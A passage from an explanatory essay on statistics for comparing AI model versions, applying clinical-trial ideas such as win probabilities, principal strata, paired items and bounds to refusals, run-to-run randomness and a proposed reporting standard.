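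0.22 × 0.76 + 0.52 × 0.75 = 56%

It loses 19% of the pairs and ties 25%, so its win probability is 68%. The win ratio is 2.9 and the win odds are 2.2.

The evaluator no longer has to set a numerical penalty for a wrong answer, but how to rank the outcomes is still a value judgement. If declining ranks below a wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini's win probability falls to 30%, and if the two rank equally, it is 49%.

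Ranking also doesn't remove selection from the later steps of a comparison. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Hierarchical Composite Endpoints with Survival and Longitudinal Outcomes*, simulated trials of a treatment for ALS, the nerve disease in Rubin's example. Analysts of ALS trials often compare survival first, then physical function if both patients are alive. The overall win probability then splits into two parts:

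overall = survival win probability + (function win probability − 0.5) × share of pairs in which both survive

In one simulation, the treatment halved the direct risk of death and had no effect on function. After 1.6 years, the survival win probability was 0.569. Among pairs of survivors, however, the treated patient had better function only 45.1% of the time, because the treatment had kept frailer patients alive. A reader who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that the treatment caused disability. Among always-survivors, the figure was 50%, as expected with no effect on function. The overall win probability was 0.546, which fairly summarizes the whole outcome because it includes every patient.

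*Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) describes a related limit. A lower-ranked outcome counts only in pairs that tie on every higher-ranked outcome, so its influence depends on how often ties occur. If evaluators rank agents first by success and then by cost, cost will matter a lot when both agents nearly always succeed, and less when one succeeds on many tasks that the other fails.

Ranking outcomes also lets evaluators use a median. Xiang, Bosch and Lok (2021), in *The survival-incorporated median versus the median in the survivors*, rank death below every other outcome and take the middle patient's outcome. The same approach gives a median completion time for AI agents if unfinished runs rank last. In the earlier example of five runs, with successes after 10, 30 and 50 minutes, the median is 50 minutes, and evaluators don't have to assign times to the two unfinished runs. If more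 than half the runs fail, there is no median time, but evaluators can report the time by which a quarter of all runs had succeeded.

Xiang and colleagues argue that this median is always safe to use, and support it with an invented trial that measures mental function.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 44% | 20% |
| Alive with a poor score | 26% | 45% |
| Alive with a good score | 30% | 35% |

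The treatment reduces deaths and gives more patients a good score, but the median survivor has a good score without treatment and a poor one with it. The same is true of the median always-survivor. Xiang and colleagues consider both results misleading, but the decline among always-survivors is real. In this example, 54% of them have a good score without treatment and 43% with it, which would matter to a patient who was confident of surviving either way. The combined median is "poor" in both groups, so it doesn't reflect that treatment cuts deaths by more than half.

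### Comparing the same item

The SimpleQA calculation paired responses at random because OpenAI published only totals. Pairing the two models' responses to the same question could give a different win probability. Suppose the old version of a system scores 50, 50 and 90 on three tasks, and the new version scores 60, 60 and 40. The new version wins on two of the three tasks, but if every new score is compared with every old score, it wins only four of the nine pairs. Its average also falls, from 63 to 53. The task-by-task count doesn't reflect this drop because a win by 10 points counts as much as a loss by 50.

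*Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) uses an example with this structure to show that the usual analysis can recommend a treatment that helps only a minority of patients. Doctors and patients want to know how often a person does better with a treatment than without it. As *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) explains, trials can't identify that figure and instead report how often a treated person does better than a different, untreated person. Even and Josse get closer by pairing each patient with the most similar patient in the other group.

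AI evaluators can do better than matching similar patients, because they can give both versions the identical item. Statisticians already recommend this for precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises analysing the difference between two models question by question, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing questions and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a program that turns a table with one row per item into a paired comparison with a confidence interval. In a public ranking of nine models, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

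An evaluator can identify the principal strata from the same table if it records refusals separately from wrong answers. When each version always gives the same output for an item, the evaluator only has to count the items that both versions answered, that only one answered and that neither answered. This requires no assumption such as monotonicity, because the table shows whether the new version answered any item that the old one refused.

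### When outputs vary between runs

Most models choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. These figures include changes between partial and full compliance, so they overstate how often a model switched between refusing and answering.

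For such models, each item has a probability of an answer instead of a fixed stratum. Let *p*0 be that probability for the old version and *p*1 for the new one. How often both versions answer depends on which runs an evaluator pairs. Suppose the old version answers an item in 80 of 100 runs and the new version in 50. If the evaluator lines up the new version's answers with the old version's refusals as far as possible, both answer in only 30 pairs. If all of the new version's answers line up with answers from the old one, both answer in 50. In general, the probability that both answer lies between

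max(0, *p*0 + *p*1 − 1) and min(*p*0, *p*1)

More runs would give more precise estimates of *p*0 and *p*1 but would not narrow this range. A patient either would or would not survive under each treatment, even if nobody can observe both outcomes. The runs here have no such hidden pair of outcomes, because no particular run of the new version corresponds to a particular run of the old one.

Evaluators can settle the matter by convention. The simplest is to treat the runs as independent, so that both versions answer with probability *p*0 × *p*1. They then weight each item's change in score by that product:

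weighted change = sum of (*p*0 × *p*1 × change) / sum of (*p*0 × *p*1)

The change on an item is the new version's average score minus the old version's, with each average taken over the runs in which that version answered the item. The table shows an invented test with two items.

| | *p*0 | *p*1 | Weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item one | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Item two | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.4 |

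The weighted change is (0.90 × 0 − 0.08 × 0.4) / 0.98 = −0.03, while the unweighted average is −0.2. The weighted figure describes a typical pair of runs in which both versions answered. The unweighted figure describes a typical item and suits an evaluator who cares equally about both kinds of request. But it relies heavily on item two, which the new version rarely answers. The new version has a 35% chance of not answering item two at all in ten runs.

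Pairing the runs differently could give item two any weight from 0 to 0.1, but item one's weight would stay at 0.9. If the change on each item stayed the same, the weighted result would lie between −0.04 and 0, so the pairing convention matters little here.

Weighting corrects for differences in the mix of items but not for selection among runs of the same item. In the invented example from the AgentLens section, the weaker agent passed a task only after good starts. Even after weighting, its passing runs would look tidier than the stronger agent's, because the two agents' passes come from different kinds of run. Scoring the process over all runs avoids this selection. Evaluators can't do the same for answer quality when models refuse, because a refusal leaves no answer to score.

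Monotonicity is also less plausible when outputs are sampled. Zhou and colleagues distinguish monotonicity for every patient from a weaker form that concerns only probabilities. Training might lower the probability of an answer on every item, which would satisfy the weaker form. But if that probability fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and the runs were independent, only the new version would answer in 10% of pairs. The trimming bounds from clinical trials assume that no such pairs exist.

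### Sharing the random draws

Another convention is to run both models with the same random seed. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that this changes only which of the two models' outputs are paired. The probability of each output does not change for either model, so the difference between their average scores stays the same. Because similar models then tend to succeed and fail together, evaluators needed up to 75% fewer samples to estimate that difference equally well.

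However, win rates can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one good and one bad response.

| Model | Chance of good response, prompt 1 | Chance of good response, prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent runs | Average win rate, shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

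Model 3 comes first with independent runs and Model 1 comes first with shared randomness. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that the advantage of some models in existing rankings may therefore be an artefact of chance in how they generate text. In this example, the rankings differ because the win rate ignores ties. If each tie counted as half a win, Model 1 would lead under both methods. With only two possible outcomes, the win rate would then depend only on each model's average, which is 70% for Model 1, 69% for Model 2 and 69.5% for Model 3. With three or more ranked outcomes, such as right, declined and wrong, counting ties as half a win doesn't always remove the problem.

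Sharing randomness works best for closely related models, such as two versions from the same developer. The method of Corvelo Benz and colleagues requires access to the probabilities each model gives to the next word or word fragment, and the models must use the same vocabulary of fragments. The method doesn't reveal a true principal stratum, because using a shared seed is still a choice about which runs to pair.

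### Where pairing is impossible

A person can't come fresh to two versions of a system. A student who has already learned the material from an old AI tutor, for example, can't also show how well a new one teaches it, so researchers comparing the two have to assign each student to one version. If some students give up before the final exam, the researchers face the same hidden strata as investigators in a drug trial and need the same assumptions or bounds.

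Live traffic has a similar limit. A developer can replay logged prompts through a new model, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-5.6's violations, but can't see how users would have reacted to its responses. *RAW* (2026) estimates how a refusal affects whether users keep engaging with a model. It compares logged prompts that the model happened to refuse with nearly identical prompts that it happened to answer. The randomness that blurs the strata helps here because it can produce both outcomes for almost the same request. The estimate applies to the kinds of conversation in which refusals occurred. It would be wrong if the matching missed some feature of the prompts, such as a sign of a jailbreak attempt, that affected both the refusal and the user's next step.

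Outside readers also can't pair results when a developer publishes only averages, but the developer could remove that obstacle by releasing the results for each item.

### A reporting standard

Current guidance is incomplete on this point. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover refusal testing or evaluations of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US agency NIST released for comment. AI evaluations could follow the model of drug trials, where ICH asks investigators to report the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event in each treatment group.

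An evaluator comparing two versions of an AI system could report five things. The figures below are for the made-up safety training example in the opening section, where each version received 1,000 harmful requests.

- **Counts for every ending.** The old version answered all 1,000 requests. The new version answered 400 and refused 600. For agents, the counts would also separate wrong results, abandoned runs, time limits and crashes.
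- **Coverage by item type.** The new version answered 14% of overt requests and 100% of disguised ones, while the old version answered all of both.
- **A whole-set score, with the value given to each ending.** Harm per request fell from 0.45 to 0.27, counting a refusal as zero. If another reasonable value would reverse the ranking, the report should give the value at which the versions tie.
- **The paired comparison.** Both versions answered 400 requests, and average harm on those did not change. If outputs vary between runs, the report should also give the number of runs per item and the weights.
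- **Bounds on what the runs can't settle.** If someone removed the new version's refusals, its harm per request could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.87. The old version's answers to the same requests suggest a figure near 0.45, provided the training changed nothing except the refusals.
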